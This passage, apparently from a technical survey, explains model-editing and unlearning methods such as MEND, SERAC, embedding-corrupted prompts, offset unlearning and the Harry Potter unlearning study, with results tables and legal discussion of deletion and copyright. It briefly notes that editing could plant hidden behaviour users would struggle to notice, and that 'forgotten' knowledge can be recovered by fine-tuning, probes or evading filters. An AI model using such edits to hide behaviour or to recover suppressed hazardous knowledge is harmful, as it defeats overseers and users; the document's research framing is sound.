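| New entities and new relations | 10.9% | 17.7% | 51.9% |

Here, an entity is something like a country, and a relation is something like "currency of". PropMEND did about as well as the prompt on familiar material but much worse on new material, which developers would most often need to edit. It seems to have learned how to pass on particular kinds of fact rather than how to draw conclusions from any fact.

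A larger editor and more training data helped, except when both the entities and the relations were new. Liu, Durrett and Choi enlarged the editor from 163 million to 3.4 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model it edits, and raised the number of training examples from 4,000 to 30,000. The score rose from 64.0 to 98.5 percent on familiar entities and relations, from 34.7 to 42.2 percent on new entities, from 33.3 to 42.9 percent on new relations, and only from 17.7 to 17.8 percent on the hardest questions, where both were new. They tested only single edits and short answers, and in a preliminary study PropMEND tended to make long answers worse.

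### When the model answers freely

Much of the evidence for model editing comes from tests that overstate how reliable it would be in use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual test with one in which the model answers as it would for a user.

The usual test relies on teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester supplies the question together with the correct answer, and the model predicts all the answer's tokens in one pass. An error in the first token therefore can't affect the later predictions, whereas in ordinary use the model has to continue from its own mistake.

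If an edited model predicts each token of a four-token answer correctly 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get the whole answer right only about 66 percent of the time. It will still score 90 percent on a test that grades each token separately.

The usual test also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, so it misses any wrong name the model would have added after the right one. In the more realistic test, the model stops by itself, and a second language model judges the whole answer.

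Yang and colleagues used questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly, and applied each edit separately to the original model. FT-M is a variant of fine-tuning.

| Method | Customary test | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% |

Fine-tuning, which MEND was supposed to improve on, did best when the model answered freely. GRACE, which stores new knowledge in an added module, did worse mainly because its models gave the right answer and then continued with wrong information. MEND's result also depended on the model, reaching 54.4 percent on Mistral-7B.

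The PropMEND experiments suggest that part of the problem is that models don't stop writing at the right point. The models in these experiments also answered freely, but they had extra training in giving short answers, and MEND succeeded on 64.5 percent of the questions whose answers were in the new fact. The comparison is indirect because the two tests used different questions and models.

The methods that Yang and colleagues tested did much worse with successive edits, succeeding on only about 10 percent of questions on average after 1,000 edits. They did not test RLEdit. Its score of 89.4 percent after 8,000 edits is based on measures that follow earlier editing papers, so it may be lower in a free-answer test.

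### Which problems editing suits

Editing works best for a specific response that somebody can check, such as the name of a company's new chief executive. The developer can write down the correct answer, then ask the edited model open-ended questions that paraphrase the original or cover neighbouring facts and consequences of the change. If the edit fails, the developer can restore a saved copy of the weights. A successful edit adds no computation to later requests.

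MEND is poorly suited to open-ended categories such as harmful advice. It needs a question and a desired answer, but people can ask for harmful advice in countless ways, and no single answer suits them all. Correcting the requests one by one would miss some of them and could gradually damage the model. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that MEND might be able to make toxic output less frequent when given examples of it, but they left this to future work.

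An edit also doesn't guarantee that the old answer is gone. MEND's objective rewards the model for giving the new answer but doesn't test whether the weights still encode the old one. If the old answer is a private address or a stolen password, the edit would at best suppress it, and people who download an open-weight model can edit the model again.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that whoever maintains a model could use editing to plant hidden behaviour. Users would find such a change hard to notice, because a good edit leaves nearly all other answers unchanged.

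## SERAC and prompt-level unlearning: second networks that act during generation

Successive edits with MEND damage a model because they all change the same weights. MEND's developers avoided this problem in a later method, SERAC, which leaves the main model unchanged (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*). SERAC stores each correction in a separate memory and uses two small networks to determine when it applies and what to answer. Other researchers have since built unlearning methods that also act while the main model is running.

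### How SERAC handles a prompt

SERAC works in four steps:

1. A user writes an edit, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", and the software saves the text in the memory.
2. When a prompt arrives, a scope classifier estimates, for every stored edit, the probability that the prompt falls within the edit's scope.
3. If the highest probability is at least 50 percent, a small language model called the counterfactual model receives the prompt together with that edit and writes the answer.
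4. Otherwise the main model answers as usual.

In the standard version, the classifier turns the edit and the prompt into embeddings, a and b, and computes the probability from the distance between them:

g = exp(−‖a − b‖²)

A probability of 50 percent corresponds to a distance of about 0.83. The table follows three prompts through the system, with invented distances.

| Prompt | Distance | Probability | Model that answers | Answer |
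|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of the UK? | 0.2 | 96% | Counterfactual | Boris Johnson |
| True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM | 0.7 | 61% | Counterfactual | False |
| Which street does the UK prime minister live in? | 1.2 | 24% | Main | Downing Street |

The counterfactual model only has to repeat the stored answer for the paraphrase, but the implication is a true-or-false question, which "Boris Johnson" doesn't answer, so the model has to draw a conclusion from the edit. The third prompt is also about the prime minister, but the edit doesn't affect its answer.

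If the classifier wrongly sent the third prompt to the counterfactual model, the answer would probably be wrong. In one test, the counterfactual model correctly answered only 12.3 percent of ordinary questions outside the scope of an edit, and 4.2 percent of out-of-scope questions that closely resembled an edit.

The two small networks train separately. The classifier trains on pairs of edits and prompts, each pair labelled "in scope" or "out of scope". The counterfactual model trains on edits with questions and correct answers. Neither needs access to the main model, so a developer can train SERAC once and attach it to several models. SERAC performed almost equally well with T5 models of different sizes.

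### Results against MEND

Mitchell and colleagues compared the methods with ten edits in place at once. The harder questions in the table include some about what the edits imply and some that look similar to the edits but are unrelated.

| Task | Correct answers in scope, MEND | Correct answers in scope, SERAC | Answers changed out of scope, MEND | Answers changed out of scope, SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
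| Questions and paraphrases | 82.3% | 98.6% | 18.7% | 0.9% |
| Harder questions | 47.8% | 91.3% | 25.5% | 2.8% |
| Checking facts | 59.8% | 87.7% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

With 75 edits, SERAC worked nearly as well as before, whereas MEND changed more answers outside the edits' scope than it corrected inside it. The order of the edits makes no difference to SERAC, because it stores each one as another entry in its memory.

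SERAC can also follow an edit that describes a behaviour instead of giving an answer. After the edit "Topic: vaccines. Sentiment: positive", a small chatbot that had called vaccines dangerous described them positively. On a 0-to-1 scale for such changes in sentiment, SERAC scored 0.99 and MEND scored 0.49, about chance level.

Two simpler systems show what the counterfactual model contributes. One returned the stored answer whenever a prompt resembled an edit. It got 94.4 percent of the questions and paraphrases right, but only 51.5 percent of the harder questions. The other added the matching edit to the main model's prompt, and scored 48.7 and 27.8 percent on the same two sets. The main model was a version of T5 with 770 million weights. Newer models use facts in the prompt much better, as the PropMEND experiments showed, so a developer today might need only the memory and the classifier.

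*Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) presents a system of this kind for models that process images as well as text. The system leaves the model's weights and activations unchanged. It first retrieves a stored edit, then checks separately whether the edit applies to the question.

### Scope errors and growing memories

Most of SERAC's errors came from the classifier. On the harder questions, it recognised 98.5 percent of paraphrases but only 85.5 percent of implications. In fact-checking, it rejected only 70.6 percent of claims that resembled an edit without depending on it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that numbers are one difficulty, since a single embedding may not distinguish "105,000 coronavirus deaths" from "111,000 coronavirus deaths".

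A classifier that reads the edit and the prompt together makes fewer such errors but takes longer. SERAC used one for fact-checking, which raised the time per request from 7 to 19 milliseconds. With the faster classifier, a question outside the scope of any edit took 92 milliseconds instead of 87, while one within scope took 31 because the counterfactual model was much smaller than the main one.

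Each edit takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a million would need about 3 gigabytes. False matches are likely to become a problem before storage does. If an unrelated prompt has a one in 100,000 chance of matching any particular edit, independently of the others, then about 9.5 percent of unrelated prompts would match at least one of 10,000 edits. With 100,000 edits, about 63 percent would.

Mitchell and colleagues propose periodically emptying the memory by training a copy of the main model to imitate the whole system. This would limit the memory's size but would also require changing the weights again.

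### Embedding-corrupted prompts

An unlearning method can use a classifier in much the same way, but without a second model to write the answer. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a classifier to flag prompts about material the model should forget. The software then distorts each flagged prompt before the main model processes it.

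The distortion changes the first number in each token's embedding, for example by adding random noise, and the model computes its answer from the altered prompt. The strength of the distortion, σ, should make the model perform like one that never trained on the material. On a test with four options per question, such a model would score about 25 percent.

With a single test, the distance from the target is d(σ) = |m(σ) − v|, where m is the model's score and v is the target. The software tries a slightly stronger and a slightly weaker distortion and adjusts σ accordingly:

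σ_new = σ − η [d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)] / 2μ

Here μ is the size of the trial change and η sets the size of the adjustment. If accuracy is 34 percent at a strength of 9 and 28 percent at 11, the distances from 25 percent are 9 and 3 percentage points, so the software increases σ.

Liu and colleagues chose σ using Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights, and 100 questions from GPT-4. They then used the same value for 100 models with 0.5 billion to 236 billion weights. The table shows accuracy before and after for the smallest and largest models in their main comparison. The first three columns come from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers, and the last comes from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

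| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.2% → 24.7% | 48.3% → 26.5% | 43.1% → 24.4% | 58.9% → 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat (236 billion weights) | 76.5% → 23.2% | 57.4% → 27.0% | 48.9% → 23.8% | 74.7% → 74.7% |

The method also distinguished between closely related subjects. On Zephyr-7B, it reduced accuracy on law questions from 45.0 to 24.5 percent and left accuracy on jurisprudence questions at 74.1 percent. RMU, an unlearning method that changes the weights, reduced jurisprudence accuracy to 37.0 percent.

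These scores mainly measure the classifier, because a model that receives a distorted question can only guess, however much its weights encode about the subject. The weapons test is fairly demanding for the classifier, which was trained only on synthetic examples.

TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget some of 200 invented authors, was a much easier test because the classifier had trained on all the questions about the authors to be forgotten. The classifier flagged no acceptable questions, and the model's outputs were statistically almost indistinguishable from those of a model trained without those authors.

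The classifier is a small language model that runs on every prompt, and the computation it needs doesn't increase with the size of the main model. It normally reads only the beginning or end of a long prompt, so it can miss a question elsewhere. Liu and colleagues suggest checking long prompts in overlapping sections. They also recommend training the classifier against attacks, since their threat model doesn't cover determined attempts to compromise it.

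*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) intervenes later, in the model's activations. It sorts the material to forget into clusters and computes a direction for each one. When a prompt resembles a cluster, the software uses that cluster's direction to rotate the activations at one layer. The model processes other prompts normally.

### Offset unlearning

It is also possible to intervene at the last step, when the model scores the candidate tokens. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, start with two identical copies of a small model and train one to forget the chosen material. For each token, they add the difference between the copies' scores to the main model's score:

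z = z_main + α(z_trained − z_original)

The constant α sets the strength of the offset. In terms of probabilities, this means

P ∝ P_main × (P_trained / P_original)^α

If training hasn't changed the small model's response to a prompt, the two copies cancel out and the main model answers normally.

One of the invented authors in TOFU, Hina Ameen, writes about geology. Suppose the main model is about to name her genre and has three candidates, with α set to 1:

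| Token | Main score | Original copy | Trained copy | Combined score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| geology | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 93.6% | 21.2% |
| mythology | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.7% | 57.6% |
| history | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.7% | 21.2% |

The probability of "geology" would still be 66.5 percent with α at 0.5, but only 0.5 percent with α at 2. In the actual experiment, the system named geology when α was 0.2 or 0.5, wrote fluently about mythology when it was 1, and produced gibberish when it was 5.

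Huang and colleagues used Llama 2 models, with 13 billion weights in the main model and seven billion in each copy. The table compares their method with fine-tuning the main model directly, using the same training objective. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much of the correct answer appears in the output. The researchers adjusted the training so that both methods scored about as low on the forgotten authors as a retrained model.

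| Questions about | Before unlearning | Retrained model | Direct fine-tuning | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten authors | 95.6 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| Other invented authors | 96.3 | 95.8 | 51.2 | 41.0 |
| Real authors | 85.2 | 89.5 | 52.3 | 75.0 |
| World facts | 87.7 | 85.5 | 80.2 | 82.1 |

The offset damaged knowledge about real authors less than fine-tuning did, but damaged knowledge about the other invented authors more. A different objective, which trains the small model to reply that it doesn't have the information, raised the score on the other invented authors to 72.4. With that objective, the forgotten answers no longer appeared in the system's text, but the system still gave them a high probability score of 91.5, compared with 15.2 for the retrained model.

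Running all three models takes roughly twice as much computation per token as running the main model alone, since together they have 27 billion weights and the main model has 13 billion. With a main model of 70 billion weights, the same two added models would increase computation by about 20 percent. The method also needs the main model's complete token scores, which commercial providers increasingly withhold, and all three models must have the same vocabulary.

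*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) proposes a version that takes less compute, with one assistant model that learns the material to forget and unlearns the rest. Subtracting the assistant's scores from the main model's makes the forgotten answers less likely. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), this reduces garbled output and damage to other knowledge. The operator has to keep the assistant secure, because it is a small model trained specifically on the forbidden material.

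### Plain prompts and filters as a baseline

Researchers can check whether such methods are worth their complexity by comparing them with an ordinary instruction or filter. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on three standard benchmarks, including TOFU and WMDP, in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*.

On TOFU, prompting the model to forget an author had no effect, but filtering its answers worked well. The table shows results for a forget set of 20 authors. Three of the four filters use a language model, and the other searches the text for the authors' names.

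| Filter | Answers about forgotten authors blocked | Questions about other authors answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.2% | 99.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 21.2% |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained classifier layer | 97% | 93% |
| Name search | 92% | 100% |

Without the extra training, Llama-2-7B allowed 75.3 percent of the acceptable answers when the list had only two names. *ICCU* (2026) tests a similar filter that must cover every request to date, with all the names in a single prompt. In practice, this prompt would be a growing list of people who had asked to be forgotten. Huang and colleagues object to storing sensitive information this way, and their offset method avoids it.

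On WMDP, a filter on the questions reduced accuracy in biology from 63.7 to 47.5 percent, while RMU reduced it to 31.2 percent. In chemistry, the filter lowered accuracy from 45.8 to 35.3 percent, while RMU had no effect. The filter also did less harm to related knowledge, leaving accuracy on ordinary virology questions at 48.2 percent, compared with 25.9 percent for RMU.

### Weak benchmarks or sufficient suppression

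An unlearning test may be too easy if a filter can pass it by searching for names. Nearly every question in TOFU contains the name of exactly one author, so a filter doesn't need to interpret the question. Real requests are harder to filter because people can refer to a person by job, address or family instead of by name.

Benchmarks for model editing have a similar weakness. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) compared a perfect scope classifier with a one-line rule that always makes the same decision. The two scored the same in all nine test conditions because letting the main model answer alone was never the only best choice, so these benchmarks can't show whether a scope classifier works well.

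Thaker and colleagues also defend suppression as practical for a hosted service. Its users see only outputs, so a filter can protect them as well as a change to the weights can. If the original weights are public, unlearning in a later version can't recall them. Fine-tuning may not remove the material either, since other researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge from fine-tuned models.

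This defence assumes that users ask direct questions and don't try to evade the filter. The benchmarks make the same assumption, so good scores on them can't show that suppression is enough. A hosted service would have to test its filter against determined attackers, as Anthropic did with its safety classifiers.

Even a filter that withstood them might not satisfy the law. Ren and colleagues point out that suppression may be enough to prevent harmful answers, but data-protection rules may require removal. In its ruling on song lyrics, the Munich court went further and treated text memorised in the weights as a copy in its own right.

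### Where editing and unlearning become filtering

Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, judge an edit by the model's answers, so SERAC can count as a successful edit without changing any of the main model's weights. However, SERAC edits the system as a whole, and the main model on its own would still name Theresa May.

Claude Fable 5's safeguards have nearly the same structure as SERAC, with a classifier that sends some prompts to a second model, Opus 4.8. Few people would call this editing, because Opus 4.8 receives no correction to apply. SERAC's counterfactual model uses a stored edit to give a specific new answer and work out some of its consequences. If the edit only made the model decline, SERAC would be an ordinary filter.

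In unlearning, the substitute answer should resemble what a model without the training would produce. Liu and colleagues therefore reject standard refusals, because a model that had never encountered an author would be unlikely to answer every question about her with the same sentence. Distorting the prompt imitates ignorance more realistically, but it can also produce a confident false answer, which may be worse for the user than a refusal, especially if the question is about a real person.

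Panda and AP (2023), in *FAST*, argue that filtering can itself be "weak unlearning", which requires a match only between outputs. They prove this for image generators whose weights are inaccessible. For any set O of permitted pictures,

|ln P_filtered(O) − ln P_unlearned(O)| ≤ ε + ε₁ + ε₂

Here ε measures how far the unlearned model is from a retrained one, while ε₁ and ε₂ measure how far the retrained and filtered models, respectively, are from producing exactly the wanted range of pictures. If each is 0.01, the two probabilities differ by at most about 3 percent. The proof therefore requires an accurate filter and a retrained model that avoids the unwanted pictures. The Spiderman example fails the second condition because a retrained model can still draw the character.

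Offset unlearning is harder to describe as a filter because it has no classifier and adjusts every token of every answer. A classifier's mistake affects one prompt, but the offset lowered scores on a whole group of authors the model was supposed to remember.

These methods, like Stable Diffusion's safety checker, do not protect a model whose weights are public, because users can run the model without SERAC's memory, the prompt classifier or the offset models. Liu and colleagues therefore limit their method to models that users reach through an API.

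## Who's Harry Potter: unlearning a series of books

Controls that run alongside a model don't help once other people have its weights, so a developer who wants to release a model without certain knowledge has to change the weights. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) describes an attempt by two Microsoft researchers to remove a model's knowledge of J.K. Rowling's seven novels. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, until its answers no longer seemed to draw on the books, then published the modified model and invited others to look for any knowledge that remained.

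### Why reverse training fails

The obvious way to unlearn a text is gradient ascent, which trains the model on the text in reverse, lowering the probability of each token that it predicts correctly. Ren and colleagues report that this can badly damage the model's other abilities.

Reversing training on the books works poorly, partly because most tokens in a novel have nothing to do with its story. If a character says "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", reverse training mostly teaches the model to forget what "my name is" means. Lowering the probability of the right answer also doesn't supply a better one. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", a model that avoids "Ron" will say "Hermione". Eldan and Russinovich therefore looked for the token that a model not trained on the books would have predicted.

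### Finding a generic token

Their method has four steps:

1. They train a copy of Llama 2 further on the books. This reinforced copy brings up Harry Potter even when the prompt doesn't, for instance by completing "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione.
2. GPT-4 lists names and expressions peculiar to the books and suggests a generic substitute for each. "Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" becomes "Skyball". The finished dictionary has about 1,500 entries.
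3. The software puts the substitutes into the text and records the original model's score for every possible next token. It then lowers the score of any token that the reinforced copy rates more highly.
4. It fine-tunes the original model on the unaltered text, treating the highest-scoring token from step 3 as the correct answer at each position.

The calculation in step 3 is

s = s_generic − α · max(0, s_reinforced − s_generic)

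where s_generic is the original model's score after the substitution, s_reinforced is the reinforced copy's score on the unaltered text, and α is 5.

For example, "Harry Potter studies…" becomes "Jon studies…". The preceding text mentions wands, so "magic" is still the most likely continuation after the name changes. The scores in the table are invented.

| Next token | Original model, "Jon studies" | Reinforced copy, "Harry Potter studies" | Combined score |
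|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 3 | 6 | −12 |
| law | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| art | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Law" has the highest score, so fine-tuning teaches the model to continue "Harry Potter studies" with "law". In the real experiment, the probability of "magic" after these words fell from 22.4 percent to 1.6 percent after 100 training steps and to zero after 120. The most likely next token became "the", at 57.4 percent.

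Substituting names can also teach the model to contradict itself. It would learn from the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'" that Harry introduces himself as Jon. The researchers reduced this problem by leaving repeated names out of the training.

### Cost and results

According to the paper's abstract, the fine-tuning took about one hour on one graphics processor, but the main text gives 30 minutes on four. Both figures are far below the more than 184,000 processor hours used for Llama 2's original training. Neither includes the use of GPT-4 for the dictionary.

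To measure familiarity with the books, Eldan and Russinovich gave the model 300 prompts based on passages from them. GPT-4 graded the completions, giving 1 for a detail unique to the books, 0.2 for a typical theme such as wizards, and 0 for anything else. For a second measure, they used 30 prompts and added up the probabilities of next tokens specific to the books. The table shows the average scores, along with results on four of the seven general benchmarks.

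| Test | Original model | After 20 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, completions | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, probabilities | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.006 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 44.0% | 43.1% | 41.4% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 80.7% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 57.7% | 56.9% | 55.7% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 66.3% | 67.6% | 65.7% |

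A score of 0.007 is equivalent to about two revealing completions out of 300. No benchmark fell by more than 2.6 percentage points.

Both parts of the method contributed. The reinforced copy alone had no effect on basic prompts, such as the one about Harry's best friends. The dictionary alone could reach the same familiarity score, but the WinoGrande score then fell to 61 percent.

Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. The model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools, but placed it in a "Harry Hex" series.

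### What the model still knew

In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) asked the published model ten plain questions. Two answers named Harry Potter. One of these correctly explained what a muggle is but credited the books to Terry Pratchett. Two other answers included near matches, a villain called "Voldemar Grunther" and a "Harry Harris" series. Ten questions are too few to show how often this happens, but the answers contradict the claim that the knowledge was gone.

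*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) searched more systematically. It divided the first four novels into about 1,000 passages and scored each by its least probable tokens, to which a model tends to assign higher probability if it has trained on the text. For 188 passages, the unlearned model scored about the same as the original. The researchers gave the unlearned model the first 200 words of each of these passages and sampled 20 continuations. For 10 of the passages, GPT-4 rated the similarity to the real story at 4 or more out of 5. This is not a failure rate for the books as a whole, since the researchers had picked passages where unlearning seemed to have failed.

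"Who's Harry Potter?" also reports the model's answers to questions. The model correctly answered that a dragon guards the vaults at Gringotts Bank, but attributed this to "the Harry Roper series". It also correctly answered that the spell "Alohomora" unlocks doors, but attributed the spell to another invented series. The training had evidently disturbed the link between the facts and the title more than the facts themselves.

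Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) made the broadest check, in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They too found a large effect on the familiarity measure, with the unlearned model scoring 77 percent below Llama 2. But when they replaced the completions with 1,239 trivia questions, most of the difference disappeared. The unlearned model scored close to the original when choosing between two answers, and slightly better when writing a short answer.

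Lynch and colleagues suggest that the familiarity measure unduly favors the method. A model scores highly on it by using words specific to the books, and the training discourages those words. Answering a two-choice question doesn't require them, because the model only has to write "A" or "B".

They also trained linear probes, like the one in Anthropic's filter, to read the answers from the models' activations. The probes worked as well on the unlearned model as on the original for easy questions, and slightly less well for hard ones. The result on easy questions may partly reflect plausibility rather than memory, because the wrong answers in that set were less closely related to the books.

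The results in other languages are mixed. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples of the unlearned model correctly identifying characters in Russian. Lynch and colleagues translated the familiarity prompts into Spanish and Russian and found that the unlearned model scored below the original in both languages, although the original also scored poorly. They also report that further training on excerpts from the books restored much of the lost familiarity.

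The unlearning also affected knowledge beyond the books, in a way the general benchmarks could not have detected. The model became less familiar with four of five related subjects, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films.

Researchers disagree on whether fine-tuning was necessary. *I'm not familiar with the name Harry Potter* reports that simple prompts can match fine-tuning methods. But when Lynch and colleagues told Llama 2 to act as if it didn't know the books, its familiarity with them fell less than it had with fine-tuning.

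### Three possible targets

These tests conflict partly because it isn't clear what the unlearning was supposed to remove. Eldan and Russinovich define the goal as imitating a model retrained without the target text, but they also claim to have erased the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter content. A model retrained without the novels would still have been trained on film reviews and encyclopaedia articles, so it could identify Harry Potter. Their model instead describes him as "a British actor, writer, and director", which means it lost too much to meet the first goal. It also fails to meet the second, because it can still explain "Alohomora".

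At least three targets are possible, and each calls for different training data and a different test.

| Target | Material for unlearning | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the books | The novels, including copies and long excerpts | Give the start of a passage and measure how much of the rest the model reproduces |
| Facts about the characters | Articles, reviews and quizzes as well as the novels | Ask direct and indirect questions, in several formats and languages |
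| The ability to write about them | Stories set in the same world, including fan fiction | Request new stories and have readers judge whether they recognise the characters |

A model could pass any one of these tests and fail the others. It might be unable to recite a page but able to summarise the whole plot, or unable to answer questions about the books but able to write a convincing scene at Hogwarts. Eldan and Russinovich were trying to remove more than the text, since they trained on 2.1 million tokens from the novels and another million from synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopaedia-style entries. Their completion test mixes all three targets. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests should be paired with free-form questions, because multiple-choice answers alone can't fully show how much other knowledge a model has lost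 or how well training it to refuse has worked.

When unlearning concerns a real person, the target is usually narrower than a whole document. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau. Unlearning should remove his birthplace from the model but keep the fact that Rantzau is in Holstein, even if both facts come from the same article.

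Their method replaces Wattenbach's name with several others, records the model's predictions for each, changes the names back and trains the model towards the average:

p_target(y|x) = (1/N) Σ_i p(y | x, name i)

If ten substitute names led to ten different birth years, each with near certainty, the average would give each year a probability of about 10 percent, and the model would learn not to favor any of them. With a single substitute, as in the Harry Potter experiment, it could learn to give one false year with high confidence.

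Liu and colleagues want an unlearned model not to produce gibberish, invent facts about the person, or leak information under attack. A retrained model might not meet these criteria, because it might well invent a birth year. Their method therefore has a setting that trades off similarity to a retrained model against meeting the criteria.

### The missing comparison

Nobody could compare the unlearned Llama 2 with a version retrained without the books, because Meta had not released the training data. Later evaluators used the original model as their main reference. That comparison shows how much knowledge was lost, but not how much a model trained without the books would have learned from other sources.

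In a second experiment, Eldan and Russinovich added the books to the training of Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model otherwise trained only on synthetic text, and then tried to make the model unlearn them. Phi-1.5 without the books would have been a natural control, but they report only that the results resembled those for Llama 2.

Retraining is a demanding standard even when the data is available. Bogen and colleagues describe procedures that guarantee removal and repeat only part of the training, but the developer has to plan for them before the first training run. Approximations that need less computation come with proofs that the new model is probably close to a retrained one, but nearly all of these proofs apply to classifiers and similar models, not generative ones. Training is also partly random, so two models trained on the same data can answer the same prompt differently, and there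 is no single retrained model to match.

### Does deletion control outputs?

Bogen and colleagues' case against relying on unlearning has five steps:

1. A developer can delete individual examples from a dataset but can't find and delete them in a trained model's weights. Reliable removal therefore means training again without them.
2. Models generalise, which means that they learn patterns from many examples and use them to produce things that no single example contained.
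3. Deleting an example therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will never output something like it. A model that has learned what phone numbers look like can still produce a deleted one.
4. Suppressing an output leaves the training data's influence in the weights.
5. Neither removal nor suppression can therefore replace the other, and a law that requires one may not accept the other.

If a developer deleted every copy of the seven novels from a model's training data but kept the rest of the web, quotations would still let the retrained model repeat famous lines. Reviews and articles would teach it the plot and the characters, and fan fiction could teach it to write new scenes with them.

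The third step therefore holds for facts and characters, but mainly because the dataset still contains them in another form, so the model hardly has to generalise. The conclusion is weaker for the text itself. A model with no copy of a chapter has practically no chance of writing the whole chapter by coincidence, so deleting the books from the dataset would almost guarantee that the model can't reproduce one, provided the remaining quotations don't add up to long passages.

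Also deleting the fan fiction and reviews would bring the other targets closer, but the model would lose lawful criticism and parody. Even then, a user could paste a plot summary into the prompt and ask for a story based on it.

### Deletion requests

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, for instance if they have withdrawn consent or a company processed the data unlawfully. Some data is exempt, such as data kept in the public interest. Bogen and colleagues stress that it is still under debate whether the right extends to models trained on the data, though researchers often assume it does.

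How a company should respond to a request depends partly on the reason for it. If someone objects that the company used her data without consent, filtering the outputs doesn't address her complaint. Removing the data might, even if the model can still infer things about her from other people's data. If she worries that a chatbot will reveal her illness, suppressing that output matters more, because the model could infer the illness from similar patients' records even after hers is removed.

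The company also has to decide which material counts as hers. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's pictures covers family photographs, or pictures in which the person appears only in the background. Text raises the same problem, and a search for a common name would also return text about many other people. Shostack points out that it is hard to formalise a test of whether a model has forgotten a well-known person, and harder still when the person is not well known.

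California gives businesses only 45 days to respond to a deletion request, or 90 with an extension. A company can delete a database entry in that time, but it could hardly retrain a large model for each request. It could instead collect requests and honour them all in the next training run.

EU law offers some precedent for accepting suppression. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to remove certain links from search results in EU countries, but not worldwide. Google did not necessarily have to delete the underlying information. A chatbot provider might similarly argue that blocking answers about a person is enough, although a search index is easier to control than a model that can express the same fact in many ways.

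### Copyright claims

A US copyright claim over a model's outputs depends partly on whether they are substantially similar to the protected work, and no algorithm can reliably determine that. Removing a novel from the training data can go too far, because it prevents lawful uses such as parody as well as unlawful copying. Suppression might not answer the whole claim, as the Munich ruling on song lyrics suggests.

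A company might retrain a model without the novels and, if it still produced a similar story, argue that the similarity didn't come from them. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because derivative works may remain in the data. If the retrained model learned about Hogwarts from fan fiction, its knowledge would still come indirectly from Rowling. The opposite argument is also weak, because the randomness of training might explain why the retrained model writes a different story.

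### Imperfect unlearning as a reasonable effort

Unlearning can still be useful to a court or regulator. Bogen and colleagues suggest that authorities ask whether a developer took reasonable steps to remove specific data and suppress related outputs. If the developer did, they might not impose massive fines when the model still produces something close to the material. In privacy cases, evidence could include how hard it is for expert testers to extract the information afterwards.

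By that standard, the quality of the testing matters as much as the method. A company that relied on Eldan and Russinovich's familiarity score would have reported near-complete success, while trivia questions would have shown that the model still knew much of what it had known. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged that their tests might miss such knowledge. They also expected the method to have more trouble with non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names to replace and often conveys ideas that no list of terms would capture.

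A developer could also combine the two approaches by suppressing a person's details immediately and leaving her data out of the next model.

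## RMU: unlearning hazardous knowledge

A developer who wants a model to unlearn how to make biological weapons has no fixed text to start from, because the relevant facts are scattered through ordinary research papers. Publishing a test of the most dangerous knowledge would itself be a risk, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses less dangerous questions. The paper also introduces Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method that needs only samples of the material to be unlearned.

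### Questions close to the dangerous ones

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four possible answers, so random guessing should score about 25 percent. Academics and consultants wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to something dangerous, borders on it or forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team dropped any that an expert considered sensitive.

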